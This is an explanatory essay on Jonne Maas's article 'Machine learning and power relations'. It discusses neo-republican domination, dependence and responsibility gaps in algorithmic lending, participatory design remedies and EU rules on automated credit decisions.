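# Jonne Maas's "Machine learning and power relations"

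## What the article asks and the idea of domination it starts from

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning systems, software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, to estimate who will repay a loan, who is likely to fall ill and who may be committing fraud. In *Machine learning and power relations*, the philosopher Jonne Maas (2022) asks what kind of power these systems give the people who build and run them. She argues that these people have power because anyone who needs a favourable output depends on them. Since it is often unclear who should answer for what a learning system does, this power goes largely unchecked, which creates the potential for what political philosophers call domination. Maas claims only that this potential exists, but she considers it a moral problem in itself. The eight-page article is conceptual and reports no data. Its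 one worked example is an imagined bank that uses an algorithm to screen loan applications.

Maas wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Delft University of Technology, partly funded by the EU research project Humane AI Net. According to TU Delft's *Jonne Maas MSc*, her profile page at the time, she had studied artificial intelligence and then philosophy of technology, and she wanted to use political theory to improve methods for building ethics into AI. The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 14 June 2021, the submission deadline in the call for papers of AI in Society's *Special Issue*, and accepted it on 7 February 2022. It appeared in the journal's Student Forum, which takes theoretical, methodological and applied papers on ongoing research, according to AI & Society's *Notes for Reviewers*. The paper was reviewed before publication, as Maas thanks two anonymous reviewers.

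The article appears under two dates. It went online in 2022, the year given in the university's record, and came out in print in August 2023, on pages 1493–1500 of volume 38. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it under that volume in *AI & Society, Volume 38* (2023). "Maas 2022" can also refer to a companion article on AI ethics that Maas published in another journal that year.

### The gap in AI ethics

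By 2021 a number of writers had grown impatient with asking whether AI systems were accurate or fair, and wanted to ask who controlled them. Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, complained that AI researchers mostly supply decision makers with accurate information and do very little for the people the data describe. Kalluri wrote that those people need ways to investigate, contest, influence and even dismantle AI. In an interview with Hao (2021), published as *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, Kate Crawford, who wrote *The Atlas of AI*, drew attention to the minerals and human labour that go into these systems. Maas also cites a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, in connection with the complaint that the public can neither guide nor reverse the decisions of those in charge.

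Maas shares the objection but thinks the critics who raise it seldom make clear what power is and do not explain what is wrong with the way AI distributes it. The second question is harder, because unequal power is everywhere and much of it is harmless. Patients depend on surgeons, for example, and children on their parents. A critic who cannot tell acceptable power from unacceptable power has little more than a strong moral intuition. This also matters in practice, because companies can publish ethics guidelines while keeping the same power over people, a practice known as ethics washing, and critics need an account of illegitimate power to explain what such guidelines miss.

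The gap may be a little narrower than Maas suggests, because Kalluri's list of what people need is in effect a list of controls on power. But it lacks a reason why people should have such controls even over a system that treats them well. Maas finds that reason in neo-republican political theory. She takes her definition of power from Cristiano Castelfranchi's work on how one agent comes to depend on another.

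### Domination and freedom

Neo-republicans define freedom as the absence of domination. Their name refers to a tradition that runs from Roman writers through Machiavelli to the English republicans of the seventeenth century, not to the US party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this tradition. Maas follows Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* in defining domination as being subject to a superior power that one cannot hold to account, even if no one ever uses that power.

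This last point sets the theory against a more familiar view, freedom as non-interference, which is usually associated with Isaiah Berlin. On that view, I am free as long as nobody gets in the way of my choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard counterexample of a slaveholder who has every legal right to whip his slaves but is mild and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to please him by reading his moods becomes freer as he gets better at it. Neo-republicans find this absurd. They argue that the slave may be safer, but the master can still do as he likes, and only a change in the laws and customs that give him his authority would make the slave freer.

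Maas uses the political version of the example. A benevolent dictator who never interferes with anybody is still a dictator, because he can change his behaviour whenever he chooses. A democratic government interferes with its citizens constantly, but its power over them need not amount to domination, because they can publicly contest what it does and the separation of powers keeps each branch in check. Pettit has held to the central idea ever since, and in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) freedom still means not being subject to another's will, however kind that will is.

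This idea of domination gives people worried about machine learning a way to question even a system that is accurate, unbiased and generous. A critic who looks only for bad outputs would find nothing to object to in such a system, but a neo-republican can still ask what the people it affects could do if its makers changed it tomorrow.

Some philosophers doubt that the theory adds anything. On their account, which goes back at least to William Paley in 1785, "non-domination" is an obscure name for secure non-interference, and the trouble with a kind dictator is the risk that he will turn nasty. Pettit replies that one can lower this risk by improving the master's character or by reducing his power over his subjects, but that only the second sets anyone free. Whether this is convincing depends on whether the subjects of a perfectly reliable master still have something to complain about. Maas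 does not take up the dispute. She says that the dictator's subjects are not secure against harmful interference, which a defender of non-interference could also accept.

Maas focuses on how neo-republican theory connects two senses of power that writers usually keep apart. Power-to is a person's ability to reach their own goals, and power-over is the ability to affect whether someone else reaches theirs. Neo-republicans connect the two because what a person can do often depends on their relation to someone else. Maas considers power-over wrong only when it "unaccountably impedes" another person's power-to.

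The verb "impedes" doesn't easily fit the benevolent dictator, who impedes nobody. The most charitable reading is that an ability is already diminished if it depends on someone else's unchecked goodwill. In her doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) gives an example that fits this reading well. A wife in a sexist society needs her husband's permission to spend time with friends. Even if he usually agrees, he may change his mind at any moment, so she can't make reliable plans.

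### Why domination is wrong, and how much of it there is

Maas follows the political theorist Frank Lovett in holding that domination is wrong because it harms human flourishing, meaning what a person needs to lead a good life. People under unaccountable power live in insecurity, and the constant threat of abuse damages them psychologically.

Domination plainly harms people through fear in slavery or a violent marriage. This is less obvious for someone whom a bank's software scores once, since they may not know the software exists and so can hardly be harmed by fear of it. The article offers no evidence on how people feel under such systems. Maas's dissertation gives an explanation of the harm that applies more widely. It argues that people under domination do not control their own choices, which undermines their ability to flourish whether or not they notice it.

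Maas concedes in a footnote that the values behind this argument may not hold everywhere. She adopts those of the European Union, which she sees as rooted in democracy. In a second footnote, she admits that the neo-republican framework reflects a "more Western and individualistic mindset" and that such a perspective pays limited attention to social relations. She keeps it "precisely for its link between individual and social power", and points out that several neo-republicans, including Dorothea Gädeke, treat domination as embedded in the wider structure of society. This is a fair answer to the charge of individualism, but it does little to answer the charge of being Western, because showing that a theory has room for social structure does not show that people outside Europe and North America have reason to accept it.

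No software company has the power of a slaveholder, so it matters a good deal to the argument that domination comes in degrees. Maas takes three dimensions from Lovett:

- **Dependence:** how badly a person needs the relationship, and how hard it would be to leave it.
- **Reach of power:** how much the stronger party can do to the person's life.
- **Arbitrariness:** how far the stronger party can act without having to answer for it.

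She does not explain how to combine them. They cannot simply add up, because her definition requires power to be unaccountable as well as superior, so a fully accountable power would not dominate anyone, however deeply people depended on it. The article also gives no way to compare, say, a system that decides a small matter with no appeal and one that decides a large matter with a weak appeal. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett (2010) argues that a just society should arrange its institutions to minimise avoidable domination, which allows for some domination that nobody can avoid.

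Most of Maas's argument depends on one dimension of domination, arbitrariness, which her two main authorities understand differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett thinks that power stops being arbitrary once it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Pettit thinks the people under the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, whatever she says in the meantime. Bob then has real power over Andrea, but he exercises it on her instructions and has to answer to her.

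The difference matters for machine learning because a strict regulator who never listened to loan applicants might satisfy Lovett but would probably not satisfy Pettit. Maas does not choose between the two accounts in the article. She writes of "unaccountable or arbitrary" power and asks that people be able to contest decisions and obtain redress for wrongs. In her dissertation, she sides with Pettit.

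### Who has power over whom

Before Maas can say who dominates whom, she has to identify the parties, whom she sorts into developers, users and end-users. The last two labels will mislead most readers. Her "user" is the organisation that puts a system to use, such as a bank. "Deployer" is a clearer word, and Maas adopted it in later work. Her "end-user" is the person whom the system assesses, such as a loan applicant, who may never see the system. In ordinary talk about software, the end-user is the person at the screen, but Maas's scheme groups a bank clerk who reads the system's output with the deployer.

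An end-user is someone whom the system affects directly and who is its target. If a man is denied a mortgage because of a bad credit score, his family also suffers, but only indirectly, so they are not end-users. The bank is not an end-user either, because although its own algorithm affects it directly, the bank is not the target.

Maas uses "developer" broadly, for everyone who contributes to a system from the first idea up to deployment, including business managers, programmers, the people who decide which errors are tolerable, and outside experts such as doctors a company consults about a medical tool. She allows that the boundary between development and deployment is blurred in practice, since what happens after deployment often feeds back into development. The developer and deployer may also be the same company, as with Facebook's recommendation systems. When a public body uses an algorithm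 built by someone else, she expects that the developers will need to consult more with that body and other stakeholders.

Maas also describes each role at the level of an individual, a group or an organisation, a distinction she borrows from Maranke Wieringa. One programmer writes some of the code, a team is responsible for the whole program, and outsiders see only the company that employs them. Anyone who assigns responsibility has to specify which level they mean, because moral and legal responsibility do not always fall at the same level. Some contributors may not work for the company, since credit-scoring software often includes open-source code written for other purposes. Maas concludes that nobody can trace the influence on a system back to one person, so she looks for power in the relation between groups.

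## How depending on a system gives its makers power over people

To show that developers and deployers may dominate the people their systems assess, Maas has to establish that they have power over those people and that nobody can properly hold them to account for it. Step by step, her argument runs as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it has superior power over them and they cannot hold it to account.
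2. If X needs Y's action or resource to reach a goal, Y has power over X.
3. End-users need favourable outputs from machine learning systems to reach some of their goals, and developers and deployers shape these outputs.
4. Developers and deployers therefore have superior power over end-users.
5. Machine learning systems are opaque and learn from data, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for their outputs.
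6. Developers and deployers therefore have power over end-users that is superior and, to some extent, unaccountable. This creates the potential for domination.

### From dependence to power

The idea that dependence gives power comes from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's article "The Micro-Macro Constitution of Power", published in ProtoSociology's *Understanding the Social II* (2003). An agent X has the "power of" reaching a goal G if she has the skill, resources and opportunity to carry out an action A that achieves it. If she lacks any of these and Y is able to do A, she depends on Y. Y then has power over her, even without threatening her or wanting anything from her, because Y can decide whether she reaches her goal.

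In the loan case, X is the applicant, G is the loan and A is the act of approving it. The applicant cannot approve her own application but the bank can, so she depends on the bank and it has power over her.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, later put the relation into symbols. They write τ for a task, meaning an action paired with the goal it achieves:

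ObjDep(X, Y, τ) = LoPow(X, τ) ∧ Pow(Y, τ)

X objectively depends on Y for an action τ if, at a given time and in given circumstances, Y has the power to do τ and X does not. Neither has to know this, so an applicant who has never heard of credit-scoring software depends on it as much as one who has.

Pratto (2020) describes a tradition in social psychology, going back to 1959, that shares Castelfranchi's view. It holds that one party has power over another who needs things from it that they "cannot get elsewhere". Dependence is only one source of power, and *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* also lists the power to persuade, but Maas's argument requires only dependence.

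Maas could instead have used the models of Munindar Singh (2014) or Özgür Kafali and colleagues (2019), which describe systems of people and technology through the norms that govern them. She accepts that these norms can be read as power relations, but she prefers Castelfranchi because he pays more attention to the individual actor and to how one person's power becomes power over another, which also interests neo-republicans. However, norms specify what one party owes another, so a model built on them might have helped with the accountability half of her argument, which Castelfranchi's schema does not cover.

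The argument that people who depend on a system also depend on its makers is weaker. Maas reasons that developers and deployers influence the system and the system affects end-users, so end-users depend on developers and deployers to make it meet their needs and respect their rights. She adds in a footnote that they can exercise this power only through the system.

This is convincing for the bank, which can change its lending policy when it likes, but less so for some developers. A programmer who wrote an open-source component years ago has influenced every score since, but she can't do anything to future applicants. Neo-republicans worry about what someone could do now. Maas counts both the company that controls the software's updates and an outside expert it consulted once as developers, but only the company has that kind of power.

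The schema also establishes only power, whereas domination requires superior power. The bank needs borrowers too, and Pratto points out that when dependence is mutual, each side has power over the other. Maas calls the relation asymmetric but says little about why. Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure of bargaining power offers a possible answer. It adds up the contributions of all the parties who can do what an agent needs and who also need something from her, dividing each contribution by 1 + p, where p is the number of others competing for that party's help. On this measure, an applicant with 999 rivals gets a thousandth of the bargaining power she would have as the bank's only customer, because the bank hardly needs her in particular. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, goes further and argues that power left to itself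 necessarily tends towards inequality.

### Why it may be unclear who should answer

Maas does not think that power over others is wrong in itself, so her argument depends heavily on the accountability premise. She takes this premise from the literature on responsibility gaps, situations in which no individual can reasonably be held responsible for what a learning system does. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that the makers of a learning machine can no longer predict its behaviour and so are neither morally responsible nor liable for it. He thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

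Maas points to two features of machine learning, the learning itself and opacity. Programmers choose the data and the method, but the system derives its own rules from them, which weakens the causal link between design and output. Opacity hides what in an application affects the loan algorithm's score and why, which people need to know to judge whether the algorithm is reliable. It also makes it hard to trace a bad score back to something a developer did, as people must do to decide who should answer for it.

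Maas gives the example of a bank that has turned down most past loan applications from one postal code. Its algorithm compares new applications with old ones, so it learns to reject people who live there, and the bank judges them on other people's applications. If the bank then trains the algorithm on the new applications, each rejection strengthens the pattern. The bank may never discover its mistake, because the people it rejects get no chance to repay.

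Maas suggests that neo-republicans might accept judging people by statistics if applicants had an effective way to hold the right people to account. She worries that applicants have no such way when it is unclear why the system rejected them and whether its grounds were justified. Companies sometimes catch problems in their systems. She mentions Google, whose photo software labelled people as gorillas, and Amazon, which gave up a sexist recruitment tool, but she notes that opacity makes such problems hard to find. A neo-republican could add that in both cases the company decided how to respond.

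The postal-code example does not fully fit the premise, because a rule against one postal code is easy to understand once somebody finds it, and a person decided to include postal codes in the data. The rejected applicant lacks both information and a way to object, and better explanations could supply only the information.

Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create them. It distinguishes a true gap, in which nobody is morally responsible, from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. The chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had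 gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted the captain's cabin with the lights it needed.

The loan algorithm looks more like the ferry than like a true gap, since managers commissioned it, programmers chose its data and the bank put it to use. Maas says that no individual can reasonably be held responsible, but also, more cautiously, that it is "not always clear who to hold accountable". The cautious claim is enough for her argument, because an applicant who can't find out who should answer for her rejection is no better placed to contest it than if nobody were answerable. But that claim also makes the problem sound easier to solve, because a law or a contract could name someone.

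### Why Maas claims only a potential

Maas says early in the article that unequal power and missing accountability together constitute domination, "or at least" give rise to its potential. By the end she has settled on the weaker claim, because the degree of domination depends on the case. She varies the loan example to show this:

| What varies | Less domination | More domination |
|---|---|---|
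| Dependence on the bank | Several banks offer loans | Only one bank does |
| Reach of the bank's power | The applicant wants some spare money | She needs to support her family or buy a house |
| Accountability | The bank makes one person responsible for all the system's output | Nobody answers for it |

Having several banks helps an applicant only if they decide independently. Maas's general test is whether the end-user could use a different system, which is stricter than whether she could use a different bank. If five banks buy their scores from one company, the applicant can switch banks but would still be scored by the same system. Falcone and Castelfranchi call needing any one of several parties "OR-dependence" and needing all of them "AND-dependence". The applicant is OR-dependent on the five banks, but whichever she picks, she also needs a good score from the company, which is AND-dependence.

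Making one person responsible also has limits. Maas says only that it would bring some legal accountability. If that person could neither explain the scores nor change the system, applicants could complain to them but would have little influence over the next decision.

The word "potential" is slightly odd here, because domination is already about what someone could do. If a bank has unaccountable power over an applicant, it dominates her to some degree even when it approves her loan. The claim works better as a generalisation that machine learning systems tend to combine the elements of domination, to degrees that vary from case to case. Maas also says that any potential for domination is problematic. This is harder to defend, since almost any institution could come to dominate people if the checks on it failed.

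### Objections

Maas considers the objection that developers hardly exercise power over applicants, because so many people help to build a system that each one's influence is negligible. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) show how the work can be divided among many people. One group may define the task and assemble the data, another may choose the type of model, a third may train and compare versions, and a fourth may monitor the result. Any of them may use ready-made components from other companies.

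Maas replies that the contributors exercise power together. This is a good reply when the group is a bank or a software company, which can decide as a group to change its system. It is weaker for the full set of contributors, because scattered managers, consultants and open-source volunteers have no means of deciding anything together. It also fits poorly with her reason for choosing Castelfranchi, which was that he emphasizes the individual actor. Still, the objection partly supports her, because if influence is spread so thinly that no single person has power, applicants will struggle to find any one person to answer for the result.

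Maas does not raise the harder question of what machine learning adds. A human loan officer can also turn an applicant down, and Castelfranchi's schema fits that case just as well. So the premises about dependence don't distinguish machine learning from human decision-making, and anything new has to come from the accountability premise. Even there the contrast is not sharp. An applicant can ask a loan officer for reasons, but the officer may lie or may not recognise her own prejudice.

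Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, whom Maas cites, support the view that the difference is one of degree. They argue that bureaucracies and companies can leave nobody to blame without any learning software. AI adds technical opacity, which makes it harder to show that someone intended, foresaw or controlled an outcome. Besides this gap in blame, they describe three others:

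- People cannot explain their decisions to one another.
- Citizens cannot get explanations from public agencies.
- Those who design or use a system do not recognise their duties or act on them.

The gap in explanation arises when a bank clerk cannot tell an applicant why her score is low, much as it does in their example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient.

Machine learning may also change who holds the power. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that AI in government can shift discretion towards IT experts and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. Something similar could happen in banking, where whoever sets a loan algorithm's acceptable error rate affects every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to her desk. On this view, machine learning worsens an old problem and moves it somewhere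 less visible. This is a weaker claim than saying that it creates a new kind of power.

An unexplained output may not make power unaccountable if the bank is liable anyway, since a court can order the bank to pay compensation without understanding the model. Maas accepts that liability gives end-users a way to enforce accountability, but she wants moral accountability as well. Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish accountable parties, who answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate the victims. They favour strict liability for harms that many parties help cause, which means a party must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault.

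However, compensation does little for most rejected applicants. An applicant the algorithm rejected for a poor but lawful reason has no grounds to sue, and one who never learns the reason cannot tell whether she has any. Liability therefore reduces the bank's unaccountable power without removing it. But the doubt does show that opacity matters less than Maas implies. A bank that could not explain its scores but gave every applicant an independent review would be more accountable than one that explained each score perfectly but refused to hear appeals.

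### Instant loans in India

The bank in Maas's article is imaginary, but *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies real lending by algorithm. The researchers interviewed 29 people in India, mostly from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used instant-loan apps. These apps lend small sums, starting at about 500 rupees ($7), and use machine learning on credit scores and phone data to decide who gets a loan. Nineteen participants had low or lower-middle incomes, ten had middle incomes, and all had lost significant income in the pandemic. The interviews were held by phone or video and averaged 55 minutes.

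The participants depended heavily on the apps. Banks asked for documents that several of them did not have, and borrowing from relatives was humiliating. Many felt indebted to the platforms and obliged to accept whatever terms came with the money. They gave the apps access to their contacts, photos and locations. They also paid fees that often took 20–25% of the loan before it reached them, plus 15–35% interest. One participant had loans from four apps at once. Some met predatory lenders who harassed them and their contacts over debts as small as 2,000 rupees. One of these borrowers lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide.

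Few participants blamed the platforms. One woman who was sure she was creditworthy was rejected without explanation and assumed she had made a typing mistake. Another participant said nobody could find fault with the app because it helped "when all others have abandoned us". Ramesh and colleagues conclude that borrowers who take responsibility for a platform's failures free it from having to account for them.

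The study mainly supports the premise that people who need a system's output come under the power of those who run it. It also supports Maas's point that this power grows when people have few alternatives and urgent needs. But it complicates her account of accountability, which she traces to features of the technology. In India, the borrowers' dependence itself discouraged them from demanding answers, and the central bank gave the apps little attention until December 2020. Much of the worst treatment came from debt collection, which had little to do with an opaque model.

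Human lenders were no better. One participant had borrowed 2,000 rupees from a local moneylender, who wanted 500 rupees in interest within a month and harassed the borrower for it. An app then gave the participant three months to repay and charged 300 rupees. Such accounts suggest that some borrowers had exchanged one unaccountable lender for another that treated them better, at least at first. With 29 participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show how common this is, or how much the opacity of the algorithms added to the lenders' power.

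## The remedies it proposes and how they have held up

Domination requires power that is both superior and unaccountable, so removing either feature would end it. Maas, following Pettit, therefore considers two remedies. Society could equalise power or make the stronger party answer for how it uses its power.

Maas quickly rejects the first remedy, equal power. As she understands it, equal power would mean that everyone takes part in a system as developer, deployer and end-user, and many people have neither the technical knowledge nor the ambition for that. This is true, but her idea of equality is very demanding. People can decide what a system is for without writing any of it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which proposes public control over AI in public spaces, gives residents power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and has experts work within those limits.

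Power can also become more equal without becoming fully equal, for example when a second, independent lender opens, but Maas does not develop this into a remedy.

### Control from outside the company

Many organisations had already published ethics guidelines by the time Maas wrote. She cites Thilo Hagendorff's 2020 evaluation of such guidelines, which criticised them as a "marketing strategy" with no significant influence on developers' decisions. Her theory explains why they would disappoint. A bank that promises to treat applicants fairly can drop the promise next year, so applicants still depend on its goodwill.

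The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act called for audits and internal checks. Maas found it unclear what an audit should look like, and she did not trust companies to check themselves. She concluded that control has to come from outside the companies, because only an external body bridges the divide between those who shape a system and those it affects.

Maas reads work by Ashesh Rambachan, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as showing that external audits lead to less discriminatory outputs. That is encouraging, but it concerns only discrimination. An auditor could have postal codes removed from the loan algorithm without making rejected applicants any more able to object.

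A reliable auditor might be enough for Lovett, but Pettit would also want applicants to have some control over the auditor, perhaps through a legislature that sets its mandate or a complaints procedure it must follow. Maas does not say who should appoint or pay the auditor, but an auditor the bank could replace at will would not really be external.

Maas also doubts that legal regulation is enough. The person who is liable may not be the person who acted wrongly, and the responsibility gap can make it hard to tell who did. If a bank makes one manager responsible for every output of a model, that manager may have to answer for a choice that a data team made years earlier. She wants mechanisms that are fair as well as effective, which for her means combining legal and moral accountability.

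Maas's theory may not need this. On the neo-republican view, an applicant escapes domination if she can check the bank's power. A rule that made the bank reconsider her case and compensate her for its errors would largely give her that check, even if nobody worked out who was to blame. Fairness to the manager also matters, but it is separate from the applicant's freedom.

### Contesting a system before anyone uses it

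Maas's second proposal, for individual projects, is to use design-for-values approaches, which involve the people a technology will affect in making it. In value-sensitive design, developers try to identify these people's values and build them into the technology. In participatory design, the people themselves help design it.

The main reason to involve stakeholders early is that opacity makes it hard to trace a running system's bad output to anyone's decision. Decisions such as which data to use or what error rate to accept are easier to see while developers are still building the system. Stakeholders can object then, and if something goes wrong later, the decision responsible is easier to identify. Maas therefore expects early participation to improve moral accountability as well as give people some control. In the loan case, applicants might ask why the bank wants postal codes at all.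 Her own example is Google's photo software, where a more diverse group of testers might have caught the fault.

This does not equalise power, since developers still build the system and everyone else comments on it. Maas accepts that, but she thinks stakeholders gain opportunities to contest decisions, and that this fits the neo-republican ideal of democracy because it allows some public control.

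Maas concedes that critics find value-sensitive design vague about whom to include. To meet the neo-republican standard, developers would need clear procedures for choosing stakeholders, weighing different values and settling how far stakeholders can contest a decision. The article does not provide these procedures, and Maas describes her solutions as at an early stage.

Timing also limits what early participation can do. Most people a loan algorithm will assess have not yet applied when the bank designs it. Volunteers who test it at that stage cannot speak for someone who applies three years later, after the system has learned from new data. They may catch a bad decision about the data, but later applicants still need a way to appeal.

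### Participation that developers can withdraw

Two years later, Maas and her Delft colleague Aarón Moreno Inglés identified a more basic problem with this remedy. In *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), they argue that participation leaves developers' power arbitrary as long as developers decide whether and how it happens. A company that invites people to help design its system can choose whom to invite, which suggestions count as relevant and when to exclude someone. As with the benevolent dictator, people cannot make the company listen to them or invite them.

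They compare this kind of participation to voluntary ethics guidelines. In 2022 Maas had argued for stronger measures because such guidelines were weak, and the same objection now applied to the design methods she had recommended. *Going public* (2023), an empirical study of public participation in commercial AI labs, provides some evidence that the problem is real. It found that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power, and had little ongoing impact on the labs.

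Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation to describe the kind of participation that would empower people. On the lowest rungs, authorities educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, authorities consult citizens but need not act on what they hear. Citizens have real power only at the top, where they share decisions with the authorities, make some decisions themselves or control the whole process. For AI, this would include the power to refuse a system before anyone develops it, an option developers often do not offer. Much of what Maas recommended in 2022 is tokenism by this standard, because inviting people to voice concerns is a form of consultation.

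Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to enforce participation. They propose that it require an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in the design process. This party would suggest which stakeholders to include and how many, since Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that a statute could list the right ones for every system. Even two hospitals in the same country may diagnose and treat patients differently. The party would also check that developers took stakeholders' views into account. Developers would have to disclose what input they received and what they did with it, and stakeholders could contest the result.

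This would take some discretion away from developers, but how much depends on who would appoint the independent party and what would happen if developers ignored it, which the proposal does not specify. It also gives neither that party nor the stakeholders a veto, although the paper treats the power to refuse a system as part of real control. Without binding powers, the arrangement would still be consultation, though better supervised.

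A legal duty to include stakeholders would also leave the economic basis of developers' power in place. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that a few companies control most of the computing power and other assets needed to build AI. Citing press figures for 2023, they note that deals involving companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised. They suggest exploring other kinds of ownership:

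- **Platform cooperatives:** workers and other stakeholders own the platform, an idea they take from Trebor Scholz.
- **Platform socialism:** James Muldoon's plan for collective ownership of digital assets at the smallest workable level, from local to global.
- **Decentralised autonomous organisations:** groups that use blockchain systems to vote and to make their affairs more transparent.

These proposals are a more modest version of the first remedy, because they would spread power more evenly without asking everyone to become a developer. Maas admits that platform socialism still lacks a clear roadmap. Shared ownership also does not solve every problem for an individual. A credit union's members own it and elect its board, but a member rejected by its algorithm has only one vote among many and still needs somewhere to appeal.

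### Whether participation is worth its cost

Giving participants real power takes time and money. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation would overlap with existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create moral problems of its own. He also thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt these calls.

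Maas and Moreno Inglés concentrate on a further objection, from Himmelreich, that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds. As they present it, participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse-informed decisions. It could be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or involved them in systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich denies that AI meets these conditions. On this account, software that a court uses may be part of a coercive process, but the court was coercive already, and effects that seem pervasive come from underlying social structures.

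Maas and Moreno Inglés grant that a single AI application may add no new coercion. They reply that AI as a whole coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts have adopted so much of it that people in modern digital societies can no longer opt out. They also reject the attempt to separate AI's effects from society's, because developers who decide what counts as a "fair" system build that choice into the institutions that use it.

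The reply about coercion uses the word very broadly. Few people can opt out of the electricity grid either, and democracies mostly deal with this through legislation and regulators, without asking customers to help design each power station. Himmelreich recommends something similar, which is to make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic. The reply may justify public control over how far AI spreads through society, but it does less to justify participation in one bank's design process, where much of the burden would arise.

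Maas's own theory offers a better answer, because domination does not require coercion. If a bank's unaccountable power over applicants is wrong in itself, there is a reason to check it even if the bank coerces nobody and the check does not improve its decisions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), who examine whether affected people should decide what constraints AI systems follow, distinguish instrumental arguments, which hold that democratic methods produce better outcomes, from non-instrumental ones, which hold that these methods prevent illegitimate authority or coercion. The argument from domination is non-instrumental. Himmelreich could still reply that courts and regulators provide the check more cheaply, and the dispute would then be about which institutions give applicants the most control for the money.

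*The urban right to AI* points out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure. It proposes spending on consultation about AI in proportion to the risk, and weighing that expense against the damage a harmful system would cause, including lost public trust and later repairs. This seems sensible for a city's surveillance cameras, but a small lender's software might not justify the same process.

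The disagreement is narrower than the title of Himmelreich's paper suggests. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, and they want representative groups to take part. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the wider demand in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, replying to eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

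### What the law gives a loan applicant

The AI Act was only a proposal when Maas wrote. The EU has since adopted it, but as of December 2026 an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives a rejected loan applicant more help. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Lenders that bought scores from an agency seemed able to avoid this restriction, since the agency only calculated the score and the lender made the decision.

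The EU Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had denied a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which refused to tell her how it weighted her data, calling this a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

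In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

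Together, the rulings meet much of Maas's demand for institutional accountability. An outside body can examine how the score was produced, the applicant can contest it, and the duties extend to the company that produced it. But the rulings give applicants little control over the system's design. An applicant may learn that the agency lowers people's scores for moving house often, but have no say in whether it should. Maas argues more generally in her dissertation that making a system more explainable is not enough to secure non-domination. A lender may also avoid the rule on automated decisions if its staff genuinely review each case and do not rely heavily on the score.

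The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It will require a bank to tell applicants that it uses such a system and to assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first using it. Article 86 also gives people harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already provides that right.

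Most of these protections are not yet available. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some uses, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. Applicants therefore probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

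Systems already in use by the new date will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could introduce its loan algorithm in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting those rules, as long as it left the design alone. It is unclear whether retraining the algorithm on new applications would count as a change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline.

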